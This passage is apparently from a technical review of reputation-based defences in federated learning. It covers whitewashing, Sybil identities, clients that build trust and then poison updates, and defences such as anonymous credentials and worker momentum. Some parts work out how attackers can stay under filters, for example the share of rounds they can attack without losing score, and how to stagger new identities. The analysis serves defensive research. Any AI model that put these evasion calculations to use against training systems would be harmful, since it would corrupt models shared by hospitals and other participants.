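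How much a client gains by rejoining under a new identity depends on how quickly scores change, as well as on the starting score. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, a client's lasting score changes after each task, and the latest task counts for less as the client completes more of them. With plausible settings (λ = 0.5 and ψ = 0.9 in the paper's formula), the latest task determines 78% of a new client's score but only 11% of the score of a client with ten tasks. If a client with ten tasks and a score of 0.1 behaves well and earns 0.8 in the next task, its score rises to 0.18. If it had first rejoined with a score of 0.5, the same good behaviour would have raised its score to 0.73.

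The second premise may be the easiest for a server to undermine. FLARE's consistency signal relies on a client's updates resembling its earlier ones, so a server could compare a newcomer's updates with those of clients that recently left, to spot one that has returned. But updates from two general hospitals with similar patients would also match, and an attacker could change its data or its attack before returning.

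### What newcomers pay

A low starting score slows down attackers who whitewash, but it slows down honest newcomers just as much. Under the beta system, a newcomer needs two good rounds to pass 0.7 and eight to reach 0.9. If the server gives full weight only at 0.9, an attacker must behave well for eight rounds under each new identity to receive it.

Honest clients often need more than eight rounds to reach a reputation score of 0.9. If the filter wrongly flags 10% of honest updates, only 43% of honest newcomers get through their first eight rounds without a flag. A single flag raises the requirement from eight good rounds to 17. Even for a client with no flags, a forgetting factor of 0.9 doubles the requirement from eight rounds to 16. An attacker can limit its flags by sending bland updates during the trial period, but a children's hospital flagged in 60% of rounds will probably never reach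 the required score.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, proved that when people can change names freely and sometimes make honest mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than making newcomers accept poor treatment, which economists call paying dues. The slides *Cheap Pseudonyms*, which present this work, list charging for identifiers and having people commit to a single one as ways to change the problem itself.

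### Starting from zero in the co-utility system

Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, start newcomers at 0. A protocol is "co-utile" if everyone gains by following it, so that no rational participant wants to deviate. The system also tries to hide who made each update, because a server that can link a client's successive updates may be able to reconstruct some of its data. It therefore has to punish clients without the server learning who they are. A round works as follows:

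1. A client encrypts its update so that only the server can read it, signs the package and hands it to another client.
2. The second client refuses the package if the sender's reputation is too far below its own. Otherwise, it chooses at random whether to deliver the package to the server or pass it to a third client, which makes the same choice.
3. The server ignores some packages, depending on the reputation of the client that delivers them. In the experiments, it ignored half of those from a client at 0, a quarter from a client at 0.25, and none from a client at 0.5 or above.
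4. The server decrypts the rest and marks an update as bad if it lies much further than the others from the centre of the batch.
5. If an update is good, the server publishes a code that lets its maker claim half the reward. The first client that passed it on claims the other half.
6. If an update is bad, the server names the client that delivered it. That client can clear itself by showing the signed package it received, which moves the blame back one step. The maker has no such package to show, so it takes the penalty, which equals the whole reward for a good update.

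At least three other clients keep each client's score. They are chosen by a hash of that client's pseudonym, and the system relies on most of them being honest. At the end of a round, they reset negative scores to 0. If any score exceeds 1, they divide every score by the highest, so the score of a client that stops contributing gradually falls.

(The test in step 4 needs care. One version that the paper suggests marks every update whose distance from the centre exceeds the third quartile. That would condemn about a quarter of the updates in every round, even if all the clients were honest. The paper also suggests a looser limit of 1.5 times the third quartile.)

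Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues simulated 100 clients that started with a reputation of 0 and made one update in each of 500 rounds. Each good update earned a reward of 0.01. In the main test, 90 clients always made good updates and 10 made bad ones 80% of the time. The two groups' average reputations separated almost immediately, and by the end the correlation between a client's reputation and its chance of making a good update was 0.998. In a harsher test, where each client had a random chance of making good updates, the correlation was 0.977.

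The server ignored 2,831 of the 50,000 updates in the main test. Once the scores had settled, about 80% of the updates it ignored were bad. But the clients made around 4,000 bad updates in total, so at least 1,100 still reached the filter.

Two clients changed their behaviour after round 100. A good client that turned bad fell to the level of the other bad clients by about round 260. This fits the rules, since a client that makes 80% bad updates loses about 0.007 reputation per round and needs about 140 rounds to fall from the top to the bottom. A bad client that turned good caught up with the good ones by about round 360.

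Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that newcomers can also earn high reputations, and that the effort this takes discourages whitewashing. That's plausible, but no client in the simulation left or rejoined. Building a reputation also looks hard for an honest newcomer. Each good update adds 0.005 to its reputation, so it needs at least 100 of them to reach 0.5 unless it also gains reputation by passing on other clients' updates. Its early updates have to go through clients whose reputations are about as low as its own, so the server may ignore up to half of them.

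A starting score of 0 removes the reason to whitewash, but a client already at 0, the lowest score, can send bad updates indefinitely without further penalty. The server then protects the model by ignoring some of that client's updates and filtering the rest.

### Many identities at once

If identities are easy to create, an attacker can also hold many at the same time. Suppose a server weights updates by reputation and has ten honest clients at 0.9, for a total weight of 9. An attacker needs 19 new identities to outweigh them if the starting score is 0.5, and 91 if it is 0.1. If the starting score is 0, no number of new identities is enough, but honest newcomers then contribute nothing to the model until they have built a record.

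An attacker can also rotate among ten Sybil identities to send one bad update in every round. Each identity then has a record of nine good rounds in ten and a beta score near 0.9. Under FLARE's rules, all ten scores would keep rising.

An attacker can weaken the protection of a waiting period by staggering new identities. If an identity needs eight good rounds to reach full weight, the attacker can start nine identities one round apart. After the first eight rounds, one of them is always ready to attack, and the attacker replaces each identity immediately after it attacks.

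The co-utility system would have trouble with Sybils even though it gives newcomers a low starting score. Suppose 400 Sybils with a reputation of 0 join 100 honest clients with high reputations. The Sybils can pass packages to one another, and although the server ignores half of what they deliver, the other 200 updates still outnumber the honest ones two to one. The centre of each batch would then lie close to the Sybils' updates, and the server could end up punishing the honest clients. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that most clients want a good model, but this must be true of identities as well as people, and an attacker who can easily create many identities can make it false.

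Sybils could corrupt the record-keeping as well. If each pseudonym has three randomly chosen record-keepers, an attacker with 10% of the clients controls at least two of them for about one pseudonym in 36. In one version of the system, clients derive their pseudonyms from keys they generate themselves, so an attacker could keep generating keys until it found a pseudonym whose record-keepers it controlled.

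*MeritRank* (2022) calls a reputation system fully Sybil-resistant if controlling several identities gives an attacker no unfair influence over it. It argues that decentralised designs always sacrifice one desirable property to get others. For example, having a trusted party keep the scores defeats the purpose of a network in which nobody has to trust anyone.

### Making identities scarce

The most direct remedy for whitewashing is registration. When a licensing board vouches for each hospital, as in the system by Tertulino and colleagues, an expelled hospital can't easily return as a different one. Phones are harder to register because no board licenses them, and one person can own several.

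Ford and Strauss argue that the lack of accountability online usually comes from disposable identities, not from anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each receives only one pseudonym, without having to reveal their name. These would be hard to organise for a million phone users.

If each new identity requires a deposit, which the client forfeits when the server expels it, an expelled client must pay again to rejoin. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* mentions collateral as an option when selecting clients. The amount is hard to set. If the deposit is $1,000, an honest client with a 10% chance of wrongful expulsion loses $100 on average by joining. That could keep out a small clinic without deterring a company that would gain $50,000 from sabotage.

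### Anonymous credentials that carry a score

Registration and privacy pull in opposite directions, because a permanent identity lets others follow a client from task to task. Bouchiha, Rabah and colleagues (2026), in *DARTIC*, describe a system in which a client can use a new pseudonym for every task but can't leave its reputation behind. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In outline, it works like this:

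1. A person proves to a committee of computers that an official record about them exists, such as a US social security number, without disclosing the record. The committee gives each person only one credential for each application.
2. The person uses the credential to create a token that holds their current score. A public list contains a scrambled version of every token.
3. To change pseudonym, the person creates a new token and proves that it holds the same score as some token already on the list, without revealing which one.
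4. The person also publishes the old token's serial number, so nobody can use that token again.

A participant who changes names therefore keeps the same bad score. If the score falls below the minimum for taking part, the participant can't start over, because the committee won't issue a second credential for the same application.

The cryptography seems fast enough for organisations. Creating the proof for a change of pseudonym took about 2.9 seconds on powerful servers, though a phone would presumably need longer. Checking 1,024 of these proofs took 8.7 seconds one at a time and 0.96 seconds after the system had combined them.

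The scarcity of credentials still depends on the official records and on fewer than a third of the committee's computers being faulty. Social security numbers identify individuals, so a company with 20 cooperative employees could obtain 20 credentials. An attacker could also pay strangers for the use of theirs.

Privacy is harder to judge. A client shows its score when it uses a token, and an unusually precise score could link two pseudonyms. Using one token for several tasks saves fees but gives observers more to link, so Bouchiha and colleagues recommend changing it after three to eight tasks. They report that a program trained to link pseudonyms had an AUC of 0.005 when clients changed tokens after every task and 0.10 when they changed them after every 21. These figures presumably don't use the standard AUC scale, on which random guessing scores 0.5. On that scale, 0.005 would mean that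 the program was almost always wrong, so anyone could link the pseudonyms by reversing its answers.

In federated learning, updates may reveal a client's identity regardless of the credential it uses. A children's hospital, for example, will probably send unusual updates under every pseudonym, which a server could recognise.

Wrong scores also do more harm when clients cannot escape them. In federated learning, DARTIC accepts clients whose updates are more similar to the shared model than average. This could reject about half the clients in a round even if all of them were honest. A hospital whose updates are usually less similar than average would build up a poor record, and DARTIC lowers scores faster than it raises them. The hospital could not start over under a new identity, so it would need a way to appeal, or DARTIC would need a better test.

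### Clients the server rarely sees

Even with permanent identities, a server can't learn much about clients that seldom take part. Suppose a million phones take part in a task, and the server picks 1,000 at random in each of 2,000 rounds. Each phone appears twice on average. In FLARE's experiments, which had 100 clients and 200 rounds, the average was 20. If selection is random, the two settings compare as follows:

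| | One million phones | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average appearances | 2 | 20 |
| Clients never picked | 14% | Almost none |
| Updates from clients with no record | 43% | 5% |
| Clients with at least eight appearances | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

With the phones, nearly half of all updates come from clients the server has never seen. Only about one phone in 900 appears the eight times it needs to reach a beta score of 0.9. A server that gave weight only to clients that had reached 0.9 would have almost no clients left to train the model.

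Two appearances also say little about whether a client is malicious. Take a filter with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 10%, and suppose that 1% of clients are malicious. Among clients that appear twice, 56% of the malicious ones and 1% of the honest ones get two flags. Since there are 99 times as many honest clients, about 64% of those with two flags are honest. With 20 appearances, the server could instead act on clients with at least eight flags. It would catch over 99.9% of the malicious ones, and only about 4% of the clients it caught would be honest. (This assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent from round to round, which is unlikely for the children's hospital.)

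Forgetting further reduces the little evidence the server has about clients it rarely sees. If the server applies a forgetting factor of 0.99 every round, a verdict keeps about 90% of its weight after ten rounds, the average gap between appearances in FLARE's setting. After 1,000 rounds, the average gap for the phones, it keeps 0.004%. The server could apply the factor only when a phone takes part, but it would then rely on evidence from 1,000 rounds earlier, when the phone may have had different data or a different owner.

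Real phone systems may offer even less history than this, since Avent and colleagues expect each phone to take part only once in a task. An attacker would hardly need to whitewash, because most honest clients look like newcomers too. Strict requirements for newcomers would mainly exclude honest phones. A phone that appeared twice every 2,000 rounds and needed 100 good updates to reach 0.5 in the co-utility system would wait about 100,000 rounds.

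## Attackers who build trust before they attack

An attacker doesn't need a new identity to exploit a reputation system. It can earn a good score and then use it, in the way that Jøsang and Ismail describe reputation as an asset that its owner can cash in. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025), a defence for 5G networks, lists this among the new vulnerabilities that reputation can introduce. There are three patterns:

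- A delayed attacker trains honestly until a chosen round and attacks from then on.
- An alternating attacker mixes good and bad rounds so that its score never falls too far.
- A taken-over client is honest until someone else gains control of it, for example by infecting a hospital's computers with malware.

A delayed attacker and an honest client that is later compromised leave the same record, a run of good rounds followed by bad ones. But only an honest client that has recovered, such as a hospital that has removed the malware, deserves to get its old score back.

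### How long a good record lasts

Suppose a client has 50 good rounds and then attacks in every round, and the filter flags every attack. Without forgetting, its beta score starts at 51/52, or 0.98, and after *s* attacks it is 51/(52 + *s*). The score drops below 0.5 only after 51 attacks, or after 501 attacks if the client had 500 good rounds.

With a forgetting factor λ, even a very long record is worth at most 1/(1 − λ) good rounds. Each flagged attack multiplies what remains of that evidence by λ, so the score drops below 0.5 after *k* attacks, where *k* is the smallest number for which

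$$\lambda^k < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For λ = 0.9, that is seven attacks. The same calculation applies in reverse to a client with a long bad record that starts behaving well:

| Forgetting factor | Flagged attacks before a trusted client falls below 0.5 | Good rounds before a distrusted client rises above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 69 |
| 1, after 50 rounds | 51 | 51 |

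The two columns match because the beta system treats good and bad evidence alike, so no single value of λ can make a score fall quickly but recover slowly.

Some recent designs still have unlimited memory. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) bases part of a client's score on the share of correct actions in the client's whole history. A client with 200 correct actions could attack 50 times before this share fell to 0.8. The other part measures how much the client's recent updates vary, which should help expose a sudden change. The printed formula adds this variation to the score, presumably by mistake, so erratic updates would raise it. The design also puts new clients on probation while the server learns their normal behaviour, but a delayed attacker would behave well during that time.

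Reputation systems with a shorter memory still take time to detect these attackers. In a test from *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, attackers started with a score of 1.0 and began reversing their updates in round 10. The system took 15 to 20 rounds to identify them. With its forgetting factor of 0.9, a client that earned no credit would have dropped below 0.3 after 12 rounds. The attackers took about 20 rounds to fall that far, so their bad updates were probably still earning partial credit.

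Researchers studied attackers who build trust first in peer-to-peer networks long before federated learning existed. In 2005, *TrustGuard*, by Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, described nodes that alternate between "building and milking reputation". It defined the attacker's cost as the long-run average of its actual behaviour minus its score, so the cost is positive when the attacker behaves better than its score and negative when it behaves worse. When the score was a simple average, the cost was close to zero.

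The improved score imposed a cost on attackers that depended on the length of the score's memory. Against attackers that switched between good and bad behaviour every ten intervals, memories of five, ten and 15 intervals produced costs in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. An attacker that knows the length of the memory can therefore keep its costs down by matching its switching period to that length. With a memory of ten intervals, an attacker that had misbehaved for 100 intervals recovered its score in ten.

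### Attacking without losing reputation

Many systems add a fixed amount to a client's score after a good round and subtract a larger amount after a flagged one. If the gain is *g*, the loss is *l*, and the server flags the client in a share *q* of its rounds, the client breaks even when

$$g(1-q) = lq, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{g}{g+l}$$

FLARE raises a participant's reputation by 0.05 for good behavior and lowers it by 0.15 for misbehavior, so an attacker can misbehave in up to 25% of rounds without a net loss of reputation. Younesi and colleagues argue that the larger loss prevents attackers from gaming the system by alternating between good and bad behavior, but it works only against those who exceed this rate. The alternating attackers in their experiments misbehaved in 30% of rounds, so FLARE's good results against them may not extend to attackers who misbehave slightly less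 often.

The attacker can do more if the filter misses some attacks. Let *a* be the share of rounds in which it attacks. Its good rounds also attract false flags, so it breaks even when

$$a = \frac{0.25 - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If the filter's false positive rate is 10%, the attacker can attack in 23% of rounds when the true positive rate is 75%, and in 37.5% when it is 50%. If the true positive rate is 25% or less, the attacker can attack in every round. An attack that the filter misses earns the same 0.05 as good behaviour.

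A larger penalty reduces how often an attacker can be flagged without its score falling, but it also limits honest clients. Raising the loss to 0.45 would lower the break-even rate to 10%, so an honest client that the filter wrongly flags in 10% of rounds could no longer improve its score.

Letting reputations recover quickly also helps attackers. In FPP, the system by Assumpcao and Villas, one good round cancels the penalty for a bad one. An attacker could spoil every other round it joins without its reputation ever falling below 0.85, as long as nobody else spoils its good rounds. A lower recovery rate would prevent this, but honest clients that had trained alongside an attacker would also recover more slowly.

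A stable reputation score is poor evidence of stable behaviour. Hazard and Singh (2009), in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, model a participant that chooses its best strategy at each score. In one of their examples, the participant behaves well when its reputation is below a certain level and misbehaves enough to lower it slightly when it is above, so its reputation hovers around that level. They note that most studies instead test reputation systems against a fixed set of attacks. Simulations that randomly generate a filter's verdicts from fixed true or false positive rates, as *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* does in one test, also leave out the attacker's choice of when to attack.

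Hazard and Singh's benchmark participant values future gains as much as immediate ones and has no last round. But a training run ends, and a penalty after the final round has no effect unless the score carries over to another task. In a 200-round run, an attacker could behave well for 190 rounds and attack in the last ten, when a backdoor also has the least time to fade.

Publishers and auditors that rate clients can also build trust before they attack, but this may not be their most harmful strategy. *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2016) measures harm by how little a user learns from good-or-bad ratings. If a rater is honest at first and then always lies, a user who can check past ratings will eventually learn to reverse the new ones. Raters do more harm by mixing true and false ratings unpredictably. Suppose a fifth of raters are honest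 and each rater gives two ratings. The dishonest ones can tell the truth 37.5% of the time in the first rating, then 17% of the time if the first was true and half the time if it was false. Both ratings are then worthless, because each is as likely to be false as true whatever the user has already seen. The result doesn't apply to harmful updates, which damage the model even if the server later works out who sent them.

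### Why a good score can increase the damage

A good record gives an attacker's update more weight if the update gets past the filter. A good record can also help a flagged update if the server lets a good score outweigh the current evidence, but not if the server discards every update the filter flags.

Suppose 100 clients have equal amounts of data and ten of them are attackers. The 90 honest clients have an average score of 0.7 because the filter sometimes wrongly flags them. The attackers' average share of the total weight then depends on their own score:

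| Attackers' score | Score sets the weight | Score sets both the weight and the chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as newcomers | 7% | 5% |
| 0.7, like honest clients | 10% | 10% |
| 0.95, after building trust | 13% | 17% |

When the score affects both a client's chance of selection and the weight of its update, building trust more than triples the attackers' influence. To replace the shared model, they need to enlarge their updates by a factor of about six instead of 19, so the updates are less likely to exceed a limit on length. Attackers can realistically earn higher scores than honest clients because they can send bland updates while they build trust, which an honest client with unusual data can't do.

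FLARE describes clients with higher scores as more likely to be selected, but in its experiments the server chose at random among eligible clients. The tests therefore don't include the extra influence an attacker would gain from being selected more often.

In FLARE, too, a good history can outweigh a bad update. Suppose a client takes part in every round, responds at a steady speed and has a consistency score of 0.9. It then sends an update at right angles to its earlier ones, and the update is unusual enough to get an anomaly score of 0. Smoothing keeps the consistency score at 0.63, and the temporal behaviour score is still 1. If the three signals have equal weight, the combined score is 0.54. With a threshold of 0.5, FLARE would classify the client as trusted and give the update full weight, although it would still clip the update's length.

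If FLARE adjusts scores after each round as the text describes, a good record could give an attacker further protection. A newcomer can make only one flagged attack at full weight. After ten good rounds, its score would be 1, and it could make four in a row at full weight, at scores of 1, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55.

### Honest clients that someone takes over

If an attacker takes over a client and later loses control of it, a long memory can lead the server to trust the client during the attack and distrust it afterward. Suppose an attacker controls a trusted hospital for 100 rounds and the server flags every attack. With λ = 0.99, the hospital's beta score stays above 0.5 for the first 68 of those rounds. After the hospital regains control, its score stays below 0.5 for another 23 rounds.

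Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, found a similar problem with momentum, a different kind of memory. Each client sends a running average of its recent updates rather than just the latest one, which helps a filter counter small harmful changes hidden in noise. With a momentum factor β, the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds, so a client that has just become honest again keeps sending traces of its earlier attacks.

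They tested this with 17 clients learning to recognise handwritten digits. Eight clients at a time reversed their updates, and a new random eight took over at regular intervals. The server combined all the updates with a trimmed mean. Momentum with β = 0.99, which averages over about 100 rounds, failed when the attackers changed every 100 rounds. With β = 0.9, which averages over about ten rounds, training still worked well when the attackers changed every 20.

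Their own method, DynaBRO, uses extra computation in the current round instead of memory of earlier rounds. Each client calculates two gradients (proposed directions of change) in half of the rounds, four in a quarter of them, eight in an eighth, and so on. The server uses the larger batches to correct errors that attackers introduce. In the digit test, DynaBRO's accuracy was stable however often clients changed sides. Dorfman and colleagues proved that it trains almost as fast as the best methods do against a fixed set of attackers, if clients change sides in no more than about $\sqrt{T}$ of *T* rounds, or around 100 in 10,000.

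Short memory did slightly better than DynaBRO in one test on CIFAR-10, where few clients were malicious at once. DynaBRO did much better when there were more malicious clients, sometimes outnumbering the honest ones. The theory assumes that all clients draw on the same kind of data, which would not be true of a group that included a children's hospital.

### Defences and what they cost honest clients

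The simplest defence against extra influence is to cap the weight a client can get from a good score. FLARE's three bands do this by giving every trusted client a weight of 1. In the example with ten attackers, capping scores at 0.7 for both selection and weighting would reduce the attackers' share from 17% to 10%. The cap would also make the server less able to favour honest clients with especially good data.

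Unequal updates, which lower a score faster than they raise it, are harder on honest clients. Srivatsa and colleagues propose a score that reacts more strongly to a decline than to an improvement:

$$\text{score} = \alpha R + \beta H + \gamma (R - H)$$

Here *R* is the client's behaviour in the latest interval, *H* is an average of its earlier behaviour, and γ is larger when *R* is below *H*. In one experiment, α was 0.2, β was 0.8, and γ was 0.2 for declines and 0.05 for improvements. With these values, one interval of completely bad behaviour lowers the score of a client with a perfect record from 1 to 0.6, while one interval of completely good behaviour raises the score of a client with the worst possible record only from 0 to 0.25.

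An honest client with an average of 0.8 would drop to a score of 0.48 if the filter wrongly rejected everything the client sent during one interval. Without the term for change, the score would be 0.64. If the threshold for taking part is 0.5, the extra term would exclude the client after a single interval of filter errors.

Srivatsa and colleagues also suggest weighting each interval in the history in inverse proportion to its score, so that bad intervals count more. Nine intervals at 0.9 and one at 0.1 then average 0.5 instead of 0.82. This makes it harder for an attacker to rebuild its reputation, but equally hard for a hospital whose scanner broke for one interval.

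Hazard and Singh give a reason to be wary of making reputation slow to earn. They generally prefer systems in which participants gain reputation quickly and spend it slowly, because scores in those systems are more stable and closer to their eventual level. Their example of slow gain and fast spending is Bernard Madoff, who built a strong reputation over a long career and allegedly used it to run a Ponzi scheme.

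Shorter memory lets the server detect a change sooner but makes scores less certain. With λ = 0.9, an honest client that the filter flags in 30% of rounds has an average score of 0.67, and a run of flags will sometimes push that score below 0.5.

A server could instead keep two scores, one with λ = 0.9 and one with λ = 0.99, and use the lower. A trusted client that turned bad would then fall below 0.5 after seven flagged attacks. A client with a long bad record would need 69 good rounds to return, even if it were a hospital that had repaired a long-standing fault. Using two scores is also weak against short bursts of attacks, because after seven attacks the slower score is still 0.92 and a single good round raises the faster one back above 0.5.

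Change detection looks for a break in a client's behaviour instead of waiting for its average to fall. For example, the server could suspend any client that the filter flags in at least four of its last five rounds. If the TPR is 75% and the filter's mistakes are independent, this would catch 63% of delayed attackers within five rounds of their first attack, however long they had behaved well before it. An honest client with an FPR of 10% would meet the condition in about one five-round window in 2,000. A children's hospital flagged in 60% of rounds would meet it in a third of windows, so the server would need to compare each client with its own usual rate.

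The server can also detect a change by comparing a client's update with its earlier ones. Younesi and colleagues designed FLARE's consistency signal to do this, partly to detect a client that has suddenly been compromised. A hospital that replaces its scanner may look compromised too. If the running average of a client's past updates includes the attacker's, the attack gradually comes to look normal for that client. An alternating attacker is harder to catch either way, because it can misbehave regularly from the start.

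The most dependable defence is to check every update in every round and reject any that fail, whatever the client's score. An attacker with 50 good rounds could still make 51 flagged attacks before its score fell below 0.5, but the server would reject all 51 updates. The drawback is that a good record doesn't protect an honest client from false flags, so a children's hospital that had sent useful updates for years would still lose any that the filter misjudged.

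Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, tested a check of this kind against attackers that decide in each round whether to poison the model or behave well to gain trust. At least two clients are known to be honest, and in each round the server looks for a cluster of updates around theirs. It keeps no reputation scores. With up to 12 of 20 clients attacking at once, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 80.4% and 81.5% under three attacks, compared with 81.6% with no attack. With most of the other filters, accuracy fell below 20%. FLTrust reached 79% under one attack but only 19–20% under the other two.

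The comparison shows that a filter can cope with attackers that change their behaviour, even if it keeps no record of clients' past behaviour. It did not include a system with long-term reputations, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better. The method depends on the known honest clients staying honest. An attacker who took over those clients would control the reference that the server uses to judge everyone else.

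## Why memory of past rounds can help, and when it cannot

A per-round filter that detects an attack can reject it without knowing anything about the client. Memory helps when the filter detects an attack only some of the time, because many weak clues about one client can add up to strong evidence. How well this works depends on what the server stores and on whether the malicious clients stay the same from round to round.

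### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a filter flags malicious clients in 30% of rounds and honest ones in 10%. The gap between the two rates, *g*, is 0.2. After *n* rounds, the server classifies a client as malicious if the filter has flagged it in more than 20% of them, which is halfway between the two rates. It misjudges a client only if that client's share of flags is off by at least *g*/2. If the filter's errors are independent from round to round, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of this to

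$$e^{-2n(g/2)^2} = e^{-ng^2/2}$$

With a gap of 0.2, that is about 5% after 150 rounds and 0.03% after 400. Halving the gap quadruples the number of rounds needed, so a gap of 0.1 takes 600 rounds to reach 5%. A filter with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 10% takes only 15. (The formula is cautious. In the first example, the true chance of error after 150 rounds is below 1%.)

If the gap is zero, honest and malicious clients have the same average score, and more rounds won't change that. If it is negative, attackers score higher on average than honest clients, and each further round reinforces the wrong ranking. This could happen with the attackers in Abed and colleagues' tests, whose updates agreed with the reference direction better than honest ones did. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that recur for the same reason every round, such as the mistaken flagging of a children's hospital.

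Forgetting limits how certain the server can become. In this calculation, a moving average with forgetting factor λ is worth at most (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) equally weighted rounds, which is 19 rounds for λ = 0.9 and 199 for λ = 0.99. With a gap of 0.2, the formula guarantees an error below 2% for λ = 0.99, but only below 68% for λ = 0.9.

### Attacks that hide in the noise

Some attacks give a per-round filter almost nothing to flag. In research on this problem, clients usually send gradients, each calculated from a small random batch of examples, so honest gradients vary from round to round even when all clients have the same kind of data. ALIE, the attack that defeated FLARE, stays within this variation but always pushes the model in the same direction.

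Take a single parameter that is already at its best value, so that honest gradients vary around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker adds a constant push of 0.3 to otherwise normal gradients. If the server adds up each client's gradients, the random part of the total grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the push grows in direct proportion to it:

| Rounds | Typical size of an honest client's total | Attacker's accumulated push | Push divided by honest variation |
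|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 400 | 20 | 120 | 6 |

After 100 rounds, a server that kept these totals could identify most such attackers, while one that judged each round separately could identify them no better than in the first round.

### A limit on every memoryless filter

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that a better per-round filter can't solve this problem. They call a training method permutation invariant if shuffling the gradients among the clients, differently in each round, doesn't change the result. Krum, the trimmed mean and the median all have this property because they never use a client's identity.

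Let δ be the share of clients that are malicious, σ² the variance of honest gradients, and μ a measure of how sharply the model's loss rises on either side of its minimum. For any permutation-invariant method, there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above the minimum by at least an amount of order

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Adding rounds or clients does not remove this error. The theorem requires at least 4(1 + ln *t*) malicious clients for *t* rounds of training, or about 32 for 1,000 rounds, so it doesn't strictly apply to a group of ten hospitals.

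The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose there are 600 clients, of which up to 120 may be malicious, and the model has one parameter, *x*. With σ and μ both equal to 1, the situations are:

- Everyone is honest. In each round, each client has a one in 30 chance of drawing a rare example and sending the gradient *x* − 5.48. Otherwise it sends *x*. The average gradient is *x* − 0.18, so the best value of the parameter is 0.18.
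- 120 clients are malicious. Honest clients always send *x*, so the best value is 0. In each round, a random number of the attackers, about 20 on average, send *x* − 5.48 to imitate the rare examples.

The server receives about 20 rare gradients and 580 ordinary ones per round, whether the rare ones come from attackers or from real data. A permutation-invariant method has to produce the same model in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. The median, for example, ignores the rare gradients, which is right only when they come from attackers.

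The server can tell which situation is real by counting the rare gradients each client has sent, and this count is already a basic reputation score. After 60 rounds, the server has received about 1,200 rare gradients. If everyone is honest, each of the 600 clients has sent about two. If there are attackers, each attacker has sent about ten and the other 480 clients have sent none.

The theorem doesn't cover a server with clean data of its own, as in FLTrust, since 100 examples would include at least one of the rare ones 97% of the time. Clients can also get around the problem by calculating each gradient from a larger batch, which reduces σ², but Dorfman and colleagues estimate that the batch size would have to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, each client would need around 100 million gradient calculations instead of 10,000.

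For memory to help, the malicious clients must also stay the same. If an attacker could control a different 120 clients in every round, the counts would be uninformative, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that the error would then apply to methods with memory too. Whitewashing has a similar effect, so they suggest registering participants in advance.

### Averaging each client's gradients

Karimireddy and colleagues' own solution is worker momentum, the running average of gradients that clients also sent in Dorfman and colleagues' tests:

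$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\, m_{t-1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the client's latest gradient and β acts as a forgetting factor. The server applies a robust filter to these averages instead of to the gradients.

In the one-parameter example, averaging reduces the standard deviation of an honest client's message from 1 to 0.23 for β = 0.9, and to 0.07 for β = 0.99. The attacker's push is still 0.3, which was well within the normal variation before averaging but is now 1.3 standard deviations from the average for β = 0.9, and 4.2 for β = 0.99. To get past the filter, attackers therefore have to stay much closer to the honest clients.

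Worker momentum uses memory of past rounds without a reputation score. Each client averages its own gradients across rounds, so the server doesn't need to keep a record of each client.

With worker momentum and a suitable filter, the error can shrink towards zero as training continues. For *n* clients and *T* rounds, the average squared length of the true gradient, which is zero at a minimum, is at most of order

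$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

If ten of 100 clients are malicious, reaching a given error takes about 11 times as many rounds as with no attackers, ignoring constants. Centred clipping, a filter designed to counter such attackers, limits how far any client can pull the result from the previous round's. The proof for this filter covers only groups in which at most 10% of clients are malicious.

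They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, and with larger shares of attackers than the proof allows. Without momentum, the ALIE attack substantially reduced accuracy under every filter they tried, including their own. Momentum generally improved all the filters, and centred clipping with momentum nearly matched training without attackers. They leave backdoors as a separate, open problem.

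Averaging should also make filters less likely to discard rare but honest gradients. In a test with no attackers, 16 clients trained a model to recognise digits from a dataset in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Each gradient came from a single image. With filters based on the median, the model reached only 75% accuracy because it learned just the two most common digits. A client's average over many rounds would include the rarer digits, but Karimireddy and colleagues ran this test without momentum.

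### Adding up verdicts instead of gradients

Most reputation systems run a filter each round and add up its results, so an attack that the filter misses does not show up in the client's record. Worker momentum averages each client's gradients over rounds before the filter is applied, so a small, repeated push can become detectable even if the filter would have missed it in any single round.

The difference can be large. Return to the one-parameter example, and suppose a filter flags any gradient more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average. If the noise follows a bell curve, the filter flags honest clients in 1.24% of rounds and the attacker with a constant push of 0.3 in 1.65%. The table shows roughly how many rounds a server needs to tell attackers from honest clients with a 5% chance of error in each direction, if it knows which way the attackers push:

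| Attacker | Rounds needed when adding up verdicts | Rounds needed when adding up gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.3 to a normal gradient in every round | 9,400 | 120 |
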